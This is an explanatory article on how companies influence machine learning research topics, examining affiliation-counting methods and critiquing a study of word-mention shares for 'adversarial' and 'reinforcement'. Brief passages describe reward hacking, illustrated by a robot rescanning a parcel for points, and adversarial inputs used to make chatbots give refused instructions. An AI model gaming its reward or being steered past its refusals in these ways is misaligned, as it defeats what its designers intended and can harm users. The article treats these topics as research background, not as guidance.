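# Industry influence on machine learning research topics: the evidence from paper counts and what it means for safety research

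## What it means for industry to influence a research agenda

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. University departments and company laboratories publish their research at the same large annual conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors list their employers on the first page of a paper, so it is possible to count how many papers come from companies. It is harder to tell whether companies also affect what everyone else studies.

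Whether companies add to university research or redirect it matters most for topics with little commercial value. If companies only add papers to those that universities would have written anyway, the topics they ignore lose nothing. If they also draw university researchers toward their own topics, other problems may lose researchers, including some problems related to AI accidents and misuse. AI100's *SQ8. What should the roles of academia and industry be* (2021), a chapter written by a panel of researchers for Stanford University's long-running study of AI, raises the concern that closer ties between universities and companies may reduce attention to long-term problems and to problems that run counter to commercial interests. The panel also allowed that industry's presence might speed up the search for solutions to real-world problems.

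Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre of gravity of AI research has moved decisively from universities to private laboratories, which have privileged access to data, computing power and engineers. This is true if it means that companies build most of the leading systems, but not if it means that they write most of the papers. It could also mean that companies decide what universities work on, but counting papers or systems can't show whether they do.

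### Presence, concentration, lead and steering

Discussions of industry influence often run together four claims that need different evidence.

- Presence is the share of a field's papers that companies write. Lists of author affiliations are enough to measure it.
- Concentration means that a topic takes up a larger share of company papers than of university papers. To show it, someone has to sort both groups of papers by topic.
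- Lead is the number of years by which companies reach a given level of interest in a topic before universities do. A common yardstick for interest is the mention share, the percentage of a group's papers that contain a given word at least once.
- Steering means that university researchers take up a topic, or drop one, because of something companies did. Evidence for it has to bear on what those researchers would have done otherwise.

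An invented topic shows how each claim can be true when the next is false. Suppose someone proposes "lantern networks", a new way of building a model, in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year. Of these, 300 are industry papers, whose authors all work at companies, and 700 are academic papers, which have no company author. Real conferences also have many mixed papers, with authors from both sides. The table shows three possible histories of the topic, using the percentage of each group's papers that mention it.

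| History | Papers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence without concentration | Industry | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| | Academic | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Concentration without a company lead | Industry | 0% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| | Academic | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Company lead | Industry | 1% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| | Academic | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

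Companies can be present in a topic without concentrating on it. In year 5, for example, they write 24 of the 80 lantern papers. That is 30%, the same as their share of all papers, so they have no special interest in the topic.

Companies can be concentrated in a topic without having led the move into it. In year 5, companies wrote 36 of the 64 lantern papers, more than half, although they made up less than a third of the field. Yet universities reached a mention share of 4% in year 2, a year before companies did. Which group comes first also depends on the threshold chosen. At 8%, companies come first because universities never reach it.

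In the last history, companies reach 4% in year 2 and universities in year 4. Universities may have followed the companies. Perhaps a company released free software for lantern networks and paid for doctoral students to use it, and university groups put aside other work. Or perhaps a public dataset appeared in year 1 and made the topic attractive to everybody. Companies had engineers free to start at once, while universities had to wait for grants and new students, and would have reached 4% in year 4 even if no company had worked on the topic. Both explanations fit the same counts, so a researcher would need evidence from outside the table to distinguish them, such as a comparison between university groups that received company money and similar groups that did not.

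Companies can also steer research with very little presence in the paper counts. A company that funds university work on lantern networks but publishes nothing itself would not appear in the industry rows. Discouraging a line of research would not show up there either, because the effect would be papers that nobody wrote.

### What "adversarial" and "reinforcement" refer to

Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding tried to measure industry's lead over academia by counting words in conference papers from 2015 to 2019. They found that "adversarial" and "reinforcement" came into use earlier in company papers than in academic ones. The implications for safety depend on the research behind the two words, and "adversarial" is used in two quite different areas.

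The older use concerns attacks on a model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a model that sorts photographs receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of about 150,000 numbers. An attacker with access to the model can work out whether raising or lowering each number would push the model toward a wrong answer, then shift every number a tiny amount in that direction. The effects of these changes add up, and the model may label a picture of a dog as a truck even though a person sees no difference.

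Adversarial examples matter to safety partly because people will search for inputs on which a model fails, for example to slip malicious software past a filter or to get a chatbot to give instructions it normally refuses to give. They also matter when there is no attacker, because a model can score very well on an ordinary test set and still rely on patterns that a trivial change destroys. The test score then overstates how far anyone should trust the model.

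The other use of "adversarial" comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated and real images and estimates which are which. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for fooling it, so each improves in response to the other. If training goes well, the generator ends up producing convincing faces. "Adversarial" here describes a contest between two parts of one training procedure, usually meant to produce better images, rather than an attack.

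A search for "adversarial" picks up research on making models hard to fool together with research on generating pictures. Searching for "adversarial training" does not separate them, since it can mean training a model on adversarial examples or training the two halves of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The image-generation literature is large. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the original GAN paper as the second most cited in machine learning, with 9,420 citations, and gives its first author's affiliation as the University of Montréal. When companies lead in a topic, they lead in taking it up, and the idea may have come from a university.

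The term "reinforcement" is less ambiguous. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play games and control robots, and developers use it to train chatbots, with scores from human ratings or automatic checks.

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises a safety concern because the score it maximises can differ from what the designers wanted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each parcel it scans. Scanning the same parcel a hundred times earns a hundred points, and if the robot comes across that behaviour in training, RL will strengthen it. More capable systems can find more such loopholes, and some will be harder to notice than this one. RL from human ratings is also one of the main ways developers make chatbots more helpful and less harmful,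 so a good deal of safety work is RL research. But most papers that contain the word "reinforcement" are not about safety, and a rise in its use mostly reflects interest in the method.

### How large the industry presence is

Companies build nearly all of the most prominent AI systems. The 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses a list of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025 (91%), universities produced two, and the two sectors produced five together. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates, so the 91% figure covers prominent models, not all models.

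Companies produce the vast majority of leading AI models but a small minority of papers, even with a generous allowance for gaps in the data. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, and attributes 68.1% of them to academia, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to industry. In the United States, industry's share is higher, at roughly a quarter. These percentages exclude publications with unknown affiliations, which may be numerous, since 39% of the 2024 publications have no known country.

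The total covers journals and minor venues as well as the big conferences, where companies are more visible. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 and record whether at least one author worked in industry. The model got the affiliation right for about 96% of 160 papers that people had labelled. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since.

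In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found a similar trend using a different method. They extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two of those five conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and checked the doubtful institutions by hand. Mixed papers became more common from about 2017 or 2018, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then declined. Because two independent methods of identifying affiliations agree, the decline is probably real, at least at those two venues.

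The number of company papers can grow even as their share falls. The five conferences in the count by Coakley and colleagues published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. With that growth, the number of papers with a company author would have fallen only if the industry share had dropped by more than about 45%.

Li and colleagues report a much steeper fall for machine learning, to 11.4% of papers with a company author in 2020–2024, against about 25% at general AI conferences. The 11.4% figure looks too low for a group of conferences that includes NeurIPS. AI100 put industry's contribution to NeurIPS in 2020 at 21%, using fractional counting, which gives each institution a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. Fractional counting can never give companies a higher figure than counting every paper with a company author. Li and colleagues searched affiliation records for 171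 keywords such as "inc" and "Google", and they also found that international collaboration in machine learning fell sharply in the same years. Missing affiliation records would produce both results. They attribute the fall in industry papers to companies turning to large language models and building up in-house teams, which may also be part of the explanation.

The more general decline may reflect where companies publish more than how much research they do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) notes that Meta released its report on the LLaMA language model only as a preprint and that OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website, and interprets this as a shift away from slower and costlier conference publication. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may also have grown more reluctant to publish work close to their products. If either explanation is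 right, conference counts increasingly understate how much research companies do.

Counts of highly cited papers can also understate industry's role, because Stanford HAI puts papers that companies write with universities in a separate category. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, it classes 19 as industry work for 2022 and only six for 2024. But Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 publications and Microsoft on five, so the drop does not show that companies have stopped contributing to the most-cited research.

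The rise that preceded the recent decline is clearest in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 papers for authors from the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. The share of papers with at least one such author was 1.5% in 1995, 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The true level was probably higher, because the list could miss private companies such as OpenAI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts any industry affiliation and finds one in 27.65% of papers over the whole period.

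In that later count, only 2.68% of papers had no authors from outside industry, so about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from elsewhere. This joint work complicates comparisons between what companies study and what universities study. At AAAI and IJCAI, Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academic researchers led most of the mixed papers, and that the content of those papers did not differ significantly from that of the other papers.

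## How a paper is counted as industry or academic

To compare what companies and universities study, researchers first have to decide which papers belong to each group. Some papers are hard to classify because they have authors from both, because an author works for both, or because a company paid for the work but none of its staff wrote the paper. Researchers have classified these papers differently, and the choice can make the group of company papers several times larger or smaller.

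### Searching the first page for names

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched papers for the names of known institutions. They downloaded 10,807 papers from the 2015 to 2019 NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR (a major computer vision conference) and obtained searchable text for 10,772 of them. Their program sorted the papers in three steps.

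1. It cut out the header, meaning all the text before the word "abstract". The header normally contains the title, the authors and their affiliations.
2. It searched the header for two lists of names. The academic list includes "University", "INRIA" and "MIT", and the company list includes "Google", "IBM" and "Tencent".
3. It labelled the paper academic if it found only academic names, industry if it found only company names, and mixed if it found both. A paper with no listed name got no label.

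To guard against cherry-picking, Hagendorff and Meding used only names that appeared in existing statistics on who publishes at these and similar conferences. Their search ignored capitalization and matched parts of words, so they put spaces around a few short names. Without the spaces, "MIT" would also match "admit".

ICML papers were harder to classify. From 2017, ICML printed affiliations in the lower left corner of the first page, below the abstract, so the program had to search up to 5,000 characters to reach them. That text includes the abstract, where a listed name can appear for other reasons. The program would find "Uber" in a university paper that mentions the Huber loss, a common formula for measuring a model's errors, and count the paper as mixed. Hagendorff and Meding expected few such errors. But most of them would move papers into the mixed group, and only from 2017 on, so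 they could exaggerate the growth of mixed papers at ICML. The overall trend also draws on NeurIPS and CVPR, which don't have this problem.

A listed name appeared in 90.2% of the papers, which leaves more than 1,000 without a label. The gaps probably affect companies more than universities. The word "University" matches nearly every university in the English-speaking world, but no single word does the same for companies. If a start-up is missing from the list, the papers it publishes alone get no label, and its joint papers with a university count as academic.

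The later journal version compares 6,802 academic papers with 731 industry papers. If 90.2% of papers had a match, about 2,200 were mixed, so roughly three quarters of the papers with a listed company also had a listed academic institution. The 731 industry papers average 49 per conference per year. In a group that small, five more papers containing a given word would raise the share that mention it by about ten percentage points.

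### How the lists changed before publication

The preprint's company list lacked OpenAI and two Chinese computer vision companies, Megvii and SenseTime. A paper by SenseTime and a Hong Kong university therefore counted as academic. The researchers added all three companies for the journal version, so such papers then counted as mixed.

They also corrected errors in the other direction. The preprint had treated the Vector Institute, a non-profit research institute in Toronto, as a company, so its joint papers with the University of Toronto counted as mixed. The journal version lists it as academic. The preprint had also counted every "Toyota" as a company, including the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which is a graduate school. New academic entries such as "College" and "UC" matched papers that had been unlabeled. After all the changes, the number of academic papers rose from 6,632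 to 6,802.

The table shows how the share of each group changed per year, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | 2020 preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | −2.9 (−3.7 to −2.1) | −3.7 (−4.7 to −2.7) |
| Industry | +0.1 (−0.3 to +0.4) | +0.3 (−0.03 to +0.6) |
| Mixed | +3.6 (+2.7 to +4.4) | +3.8 (+2.8 to +4.9) |

With either set of lists, the share of mixed papers rose, the academic share fell, and the industry share stayed about the same. The academic share fell more steeply in the journal version, probably because of the companies added to its lists, whose joint papers no longer count as academic.

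If the program had labelled the same fraction of papers every year, the three changes would add up to about zero. They add up to +0.8 points in the preprint and +0.4 in the journal version, which suggests that the lists matched more papers in later years, possibly because some of the names came from statistics on the 2019 conferences. Better matching may explain a little of the growth in mixed papers, but the effect is too small to explain most of it. The growth was also limited to that period, as the later decline at AAAI and IJCAI shows.

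### Four other rules

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) counted a paper as company research if at least one author was affiliated with a company, and compared these papers with all the rest. They took affiliations from a Microsoft database and matched them to GRID, a public register that records whether an institution is a company, a university or something else. A register covers far more institutions than a hand-made list, but it also has gaps. GRID did not include OpenAI, and the Microsoft database filed DeepMind's papers under Google, so the researchers collected both laboratories' papers from their websites.

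This rule counts all mixed papers as company papers. In Hagendorff and Meding's data, it would expand the company group from 731 papers to about 2,900, most of them written jointly with universities. This can make a real difference between the sectors look smaller. Suppose a topic appears in 40% of industry papers, 30% of mixed papers and 20% of academic papers. If there are three mixed papers for every industry paper, the combined company group has a rate of 32.5%, and the gap with academia falls from 20 points to 12.5.

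Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, wanted only papers with a strong connection to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they included a paper if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, so this rule leaves out papers to which a company contributed only a minor co-author. It also leaves out papers written by a student supervised by a company scientist, unless the company put them on its website.

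*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using fractional counting for both papers and citations. This reduced the universities' total from 6,104 papers to 3,578 and the companies' from 2,157 to 1,527. The universities lost proportionally more, presumably because a larger share of the authors on their papers came from institutions outside their own group. As a result, the companies' share of the combined total rose from 26% to 30%.

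Fractional counting still requires a rule for authors with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation, favoring institutions in their study over those outside it. A professor who listed both the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind would count entirely toward DeepMind, because Toronto was not one of the six universities in the study.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* classifies papers by who funded them, regardless of where the authors work. The researchers started with 78,333 funder names that the publication database Scopus had extracted, mainly from acknowledgements. They checked the roughly 4,200 most frequent names by hand and counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. They then used approximate name matching to find variants of the same companies' names among the rarer ones, which brought the total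 to 3,136 industry funder names.

By this measure, industry funded 10% of papers at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge support, and they note that their method gives lower figures than counting affiliations. It can also miss research that companies fund through salaries, since a paper written entirely by Google employees may have no outside funding to acknowledge and would then count as unfunded.

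### One paper under five rules

The table's example is a hypothetical paper with four authors, two at OpenAI and two at the University of California, Berkeley. The first author is at Berkeley, and the acknowledgements list Google as a funder. The paper is assumed to meet each study's other conditions, such as those on date and subject.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Names in the header, journal lists | Mixed |
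| Names in the header, preprint lists | Academic if the header has "University of California, Berkeley"; no label if it has "UC Berkeley" |
| Any company author | Company paper if OpenAI lists it on its website; otherwise not |
| First author or company website | Left out, unless OpenAI lists it on its website |
| Fractional counting | Half a paper for OpenAI and half for Berkeley |
| Acknowledged funding | Industry-funded, because of Google |

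Some of these differences are accidents of the data that have nothing to do with industry influence, such as whether authors write "UC Berkeley" or the full name, or OpenAI's absence from a register. Other differences are deliberate. Fractional counting is best for measuring how much of a field's research companies carry out, because the shares add up to the actual number of papers. Keeping mixed papers separate is better for comparing topics, even though it leaves a small industry group. Finding out whether companies steer university research requires funding data, since only the last rule in the example reflects Google's involvement.

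### Ties that affiliations do not show

Every affiliation count depends on which affiliations authors list. Hagendorff and Meding say they could not detect researchers who held both a university and a company post but named only one. If a professor with a part-time job at a company lists only the university, the paper counts as academic. If the professor lists both, even a single-author paper counts as mixed. Some of the growth in mixed papers could therefore come from more people holding or declaring two posts, rather than from more collaboration between separate groups.

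Counting a paper as academic can also hide company support. Hagendorff and Meding searched the acknowledgements of academic papers for company names and found one in 15% to 20% of them. The journal version reports roughly 20%, with no significant trend over time. It had readable acknowledgements for 5,373 of its 6,802 academic papers, so more than 1,000 academic papers named a company, compared with 731 papers in the industry group. Not all of the academic papers that named a company had company funding, since a search for "Google" also finds authors thanking a friend at Google for comments.

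If company support affects what university researchers study, counting these papers as academic makes the two sectors look more alike than they are. Suppose that 40% of papers with company ties mention a topic, against 20% of papers without them. If a fifth of the academic group has such ties, its overall rate is 24%, and the measured gap between industry and academia is 16 points instead of 20. A small gap between the sectors is therefore weak evidence that companies have little influence, because companies may be influencing both groups.

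Hagendorff and Meding searched the full text of more than 10,000 papers for "conflict of interest" and "disclosure" and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three. Medical journals had long required such statements, but machine learning had no such requirement, and most authors had no set place to declare a conflict. The low number is therefore weak evidence about the honesty of individual authors.

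In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg counted any paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. They labelled affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing by searching for brand names and for business abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". The share of papers with a company author stayed below 25% between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It varied by venue, from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences.

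These figures are best read as a count of company involvement. Bosten and Kleinberg argue that a conflict of interest exists when an academic researcher also has a company affiliation, because the two roles can have competing aims. But their count includes many papers on which nobody had both roles, such as those written entirely by company staff. People with both roles may be fairly rare. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million articles across the sciences in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. They also stress that a conflict of interest does not mean that anyone acted on it.

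The result also depends on which companies are counted. Bosten and Kleinberg's 36% for 2022 is more than twice the 14% that Abdalla and colleagues found with their list of 100 large companies, partly because Bosten and Kleinberg searched for "Ltd" and "GmbH", which finds small companies too. The two studies covered different sets of papers, so the choice of companies may not explain the whole gap.

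### What authors have to disclose now

Since 2020, the year after Hagendorff and Meding's data end, NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* has required authors whose papers are accepted to disclose funding that could create a conflict of interest. Under the current rules, in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), the final version of a paper must include two kinds of information.

- Funding covers any outside support for the work during the 36 months before submission, including donated computer hardware, cloud computing and scholarships.
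- Competing interests cover other financial relationships from the same period that people could see as influencing the paper, such as part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies and paid lectures. Authors must report these whatever the amount, but they need not repeat an employer that they already list as their primary affiliation.

In the example above, Google's money would appear under funding. If one of the Berkeley authors had spent a sabbatical at a third company two years earlier, the sabbatical would appear under competing interests, but no affiliation rule would detect it.

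ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference's policy for 2026, requires disclosure earlier in the process but leaves more to the authors' judgement. When they submit a paper, authors must declare any financial conflict that someone could reasonably think influenced the work. The policy's example is industry funding for a paper that evaluates or promotes the funder's product. The program chairs and the integrity chair see the declaration, but reviewers normally do not. After acceptance, authors must add a brief statement on relevant conflicts and sources of financial support. An author who once consulted for a company might reasonably decide that the job had no bearing on the paper and leave it out at ICML, while NeurIPS would be more likely to require its disclosure.

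The Association for Computational Linguistics runs the main conferences on language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg found nothing in its code of ethics that requires authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. They suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

Disclosure statements could improve future counts, because researchers could use them to separate academic papers with company ties from those without. NeurIPS also requires authors to keep a public career history, including consulting work and sabbaticals, on OpenReview, the website that handles its submissions. Comparing those histories with the affiliations printed on papers would reveal some of the second jobs that a header search misses. For papers from 2015 to 2019, researchers have little more than the affiliations and acknowledgements that authors chose to write.

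## The count of "adversarial" and "reinforcement" in papers from 2015 to 2019

Hagendorff and Meding sorted the NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR papers into academic, industry and mixed groups, then compared the groups to see which takes up successful ideas first. They calculated the percentage of each group's papers that contained the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement" in each year from 2015 to 2019. The share was about 11 percentage points higher for industry papers, and the researchers concluded that academia was roughly two years behind. The gap is a fairly solid finding about those papers, but the two-year estimate is harder to support because the statistical model that produced the gap implies a lead of about one year.

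### The words and the search

Hagendorff and Meding chose words for methods that had become important to the field. They chose "adversarial" to cover both generative adversarial networks (GANs) and attacks on neural networks, and they trace the attacks to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. These methods and reinforcement learning (RL) all predate the first papers in the count, so the results show how quickly each group adopted existing methods.

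The program searched the text of each paper, including the list of references but not separate supplements. It followed the same matching rules as the search for affiliations, so a search for "adversarial" also matched "adversarially". To avoid accidental matches, the researchers compared their search terms with a long list of English words.

A single mention of a word, even in the reference list, is enough for a paper to count. A face recognition paper that cites *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the original GAN paper, counts even if "adversarial" appears nowhere else in it. Citing the 2013 work on attacks is not enough, because its title, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, does not contain the word. The mention share is therefore much higher than the share of papers that are about either topic, and it depends a little on the titles of earlier papers.

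Hagendorff and Meding report one combined share for "adversarial" and "reinforcement", apparently the percentage of papers containing at least one of the two words. This figure doesn't show whether companies were ahead on image generation, adversarial attacks, reinforcement learning or all three.

### The model

The data consist of one share for each group at each conference in each year, such as the share among industry papers at ICML 2017. With three groups, three conferences and five years, there are up to 45 of these points. The researchers fitted a linear model to them, taking into account how uncertain each point was. With the coefficients from the preprint, and with years counted from 2015, the model is:

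mention share = b + 0.114 × years + 0.152 × ICML + 0.169 × NeurIPS + 0.115 × industry + 0.070 × mixed

The conference and group terms equal 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't. CVPR and academia are the baselines and have no terms, so b is the model's estimate for academic papers at CVPR in 2015. The estimate for industry papers at NeurIPS in 2017 is about 51 percentage points above b: 0.228 for two years of growth, 0.169 for NeurIPS and 0.115 for industry.

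According to the model, use of the two words rose by 11.4 points a year. Industry papers were 11.5 points above academic papers from the same conference and year, and mixed papers were 7.0 points above them. The conference made a bigger difference than the authors' employers did. ICML was 15.2 points above CVPR and NeurIPS was 16.9 points above it, which is not surprising because CVPR is a computer vision conference and much of reinforcement learning has little to do with images.

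The journal version, which used the corrected lists of institutions, gives a gap between industry and academia of 11.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 17.2. The preprint's interval was 5.4 to 17.7. Moving several companies and institutes between groups barely changed this result. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be anywhere from about half the estimate to about one and a half times it.

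### One year or two

Hagendorff and Meding read the two-year figure off their graph, and only for ICML and NeurIPS. They did not calculate a lead from the model, but their coefficients imply one. The model gives every group a straight line with the same slope. If industry is 11.5 points higher and the lines rise by 11.4 points a year, academia needs 0.115 ÷ 0.114, or about one year, to reach industry's current level. The table applies the preprint coefficients to NeurIPS. Each number is the model's mention share in percentage points above b.

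| Group at NeurIPS | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 16.9 | 28.3 | 39.7 | 51.2 | 62.6 |
| Mixed | 24.0 | 35.4 | 46.8 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| Industry | 28.4 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 | 74.1 |

Each industry figure nearly matches the academic figure for the following year. Mixed papers are about seven months ahead of academic ones.

If the yearly rise is treated as exact, dividing both ends of the preprint's interval for the gap by it gives a lead of between six and nineteen months, which is less than two years. Under the model, a two-year lead would require a gap of about 23 points, twice the estimate.

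The results from the graph and the model could differ for at least three reasons. First, the model averages over all three conferences, while the two-year reading leaves out CVPR. If industry and academia used the words equally often at CVPR, and each conference had the same weight and the same yearly rise, the gap at ICML and NeurIPS would have to average about 17 points, or a lead of a year and a half, to produce an overall gap of 11.5 points. For the lead at those two conferences to be a full two years, academia would have to be about a year ahead of industry at CVPR. Leaving out CVPR could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

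Another reason is that real curves are not straight lines. In the invented example below, industry is exactly 11 points ahead every year, but growth starts slowly and then speeds up.

| Invented mention shares | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 20% | 25% | 31% | 45% | 60% |
| Industry | 31% | 36% | 42% | 56% | 71% |

Industry's share was 31% in 2015 and academia's reached that level in 2017, which gives industry a lead of two years, or possibly more, since industry could have reached 31% before the data begin. But industry reached 56% in 2018, and academia passed that level less than a year later. A straight line through the academic shares would rise by about 10 points a year and imply a lead of just over one year. The early years alone and a line fitted to all the years therefore give different estimates of the lead, and neither reading is a mistake.

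The last reason is that the points on the graph are imprecise. An average industry point is based on 49 papers. If about half of them contain one of the words, the 95% confidence interval for that point runs from roughly 37% to 63%. At the average rate of growth, the share takes more than two years to rise by that much, so a lead measured between two individual points could easily be off by a year.

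The evidence fits an industry lead of about one year across the three conferences, and perhaps somewhat more at ICML and NeurIPS. This estimate assumes that academia was heading toward the same level of use as industry. While use of a word is rising, any steady difference in how often two groups use it can be converted into years, so the model can't show whether one group adopted a method earlier or simply has more use for it. For example, the same calculation would put NeurIPS eighteen months ahead of CVPR, although vision researchers may never have been heading toward as much RL as researchers at NeurIPS.

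### The check with "deep" and "convolution"

Hagendorff and Meding repeated the count with two words that were already much more common. "Deep" refers to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. "Convolution" refers to a type of network, widely used for images, that applies the same small filter to every part of its input. The researchers report similar trends for both words and show the curves in a supplement, but they do not quantify any gap or lead.

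The industry and mixed shares for "deep" may be too high. The search matched parts of words, and DeepMind is on the list of companies. Unless the search excluded the company's name, every paper with a DeepMind address would match "deep" whatever its topic. "Convolution" doesn't have this problem, so it is the better check of the two.

*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) found no obvious industry lead in the same kind of research. The study examined 14,686 papers from five vision conferences, including CVPR, between 2010 and 2019. It used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words occurring together into topics and estimates how much of each topic a paper contains. The model had 20 topics, and each paper was assigned to its strongest one. One topic had "network", "deep", "feature", "neural" and "convolutional" as its top words.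 Each topic's yearly share of papers followed similar trends in industry and academia. Changing the number of topics did not change the results much.

The two studies may be compatible. Kotseruba and colleagues had only 548 papers written entirely by company researchers, so they also included 3,399 papers with mixed affiliations in their industry results. In the two-word model, mixed papers are closer to academic ones than industry papers are. If that model's coefficients applied to the combined group, the group would be 7.7 points above academia and about eight months ahead, a lead that would be hard to see in a plot with one point per year. Kotseruba and colleagues also assigned each paper to a single topic, which misses passing mentions that the word count includes. So their study does not rule out a short lead for companies in computer vision, but a two-year lead in deep learning should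 have been visible.

### How the claim changed

The preprint's abstract states that industry publishes papers on trending topics "on average two years earlier than academia". The count doesn't support a claim that strong. It covers only one pair of words, too few topics for an average, and a two-year lead fit only two of the three conferences. Many of the counted papers were also not about these topics, since a single citation was enough to include a paper.

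In an early version of the preprint, the researchers stated the two-year lead in a section heading and gave no statistical test of the difference. They later added the linear model and its 11.5-point gap, but left the two-year estimate next to it without comparing the two.

The abstract of the journal version is more careful, stating only that industry papers mention terms related to particular trending topics earlier than academic papers do. It no longer gives the number of years, and it no longer suggests that the papers are about the topics or that the result holds for trending topics in general. The main text still says that academia lags by roughly two years at ICML and NeurIPS.

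Other parts of the journal version still make stronger claims than its abstract. The researchers reason that whoever mentioned a method before it became standard most probably also pushed it, and they conclude that industry papers are a strong driving force for promising methods. The count does not establish this. A company paper might mention RL because university research had already made it popular, and it would still count toward industry's lead.

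Later researchers still cite the two-year figure. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, write that academic papers seem to lag roughly two years behind company papers in mentioning trending topics. They list "deep" and "convolution" alongside the original two words and do not mention that the estimate was only for ICML and NeurIPS. Someone who read only their summary would think the estimate covered four words and three conferences.

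### Whether anyone has repeated the count

No one appears to have published a repeat of the two-word count on papers from 2020 or later. Anyone repeating it would have to collect the papers again. Hagendorff and Meding said that legal restrictions prevented them from sharing their database or the script that downloaded it, and that their analysis code was unusable without the database. They did publish their word lists and search rules, which should be enough to rebuild most of the study.

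Several newer studies cover related ground.

- *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five conferences from 2017 to 2025, including the three in the original count. It takes the topics from titles and authors' keywords, so it does not pick up words that appear only in the body of a paper or its references.
- *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) searches more than 160,000 papers from 77 computer science conferences for work on large language models, and examines which academic and industry institutions have the highest output and impact.
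- Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, follow phrases from the abstract of one paper to the abstracts of papers that cite it. This measures how well an idea spreads after publication, which is a different question from who used it first.

Repeating the study on newer papers could give much more precise results. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts a combined 3,488 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR in 2019 and 9,384 in 2024. If industry's share of papers in 2024 was the same as in the original data, that year alone would include more than 600 industry papers, compared with 731 in all five years of the first study.

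A new count would need different words, though. If the trend in the original model had continued, the share for industry papers at NeurIPS would have passed 100% by about 2022. Growth must slow as a word becomes nearly universal, and the gap between the groups must shrink too. "Reinforcement" has also become less useful as a sign of interest in RL, because developers now routinely use RL to train chatbots, and a paper may use the word only to describe how someone else built the model it studies. A new count would be more informative if it tracked methods that were still rare in 2020.

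## What counting words in published papers can and cannot show

From 2015 to 2019, the share of papers containing "adversarial" or "reinforcement" was 11.2 percentage points higher in industry than in academia. Hagendorff and Meding take this as evidence that companies set research trends. The gap is probably real, but it could have other causes, such as citation habits or hiring. Researchers could test most of these explanations with the same kind of data, but only for published research, because work that companies keep to themselves never enters the data.

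### Mentioning a method and studying it

Hagendorff and Meding left each paper's reference list in the text they searched because it "gives an insight into the content". This is partly right, since a paper that cites thirty works on reinforcement learning is very likely about reinforcement learning, but they counted a paper with one such citation the same as a paper with thirty.

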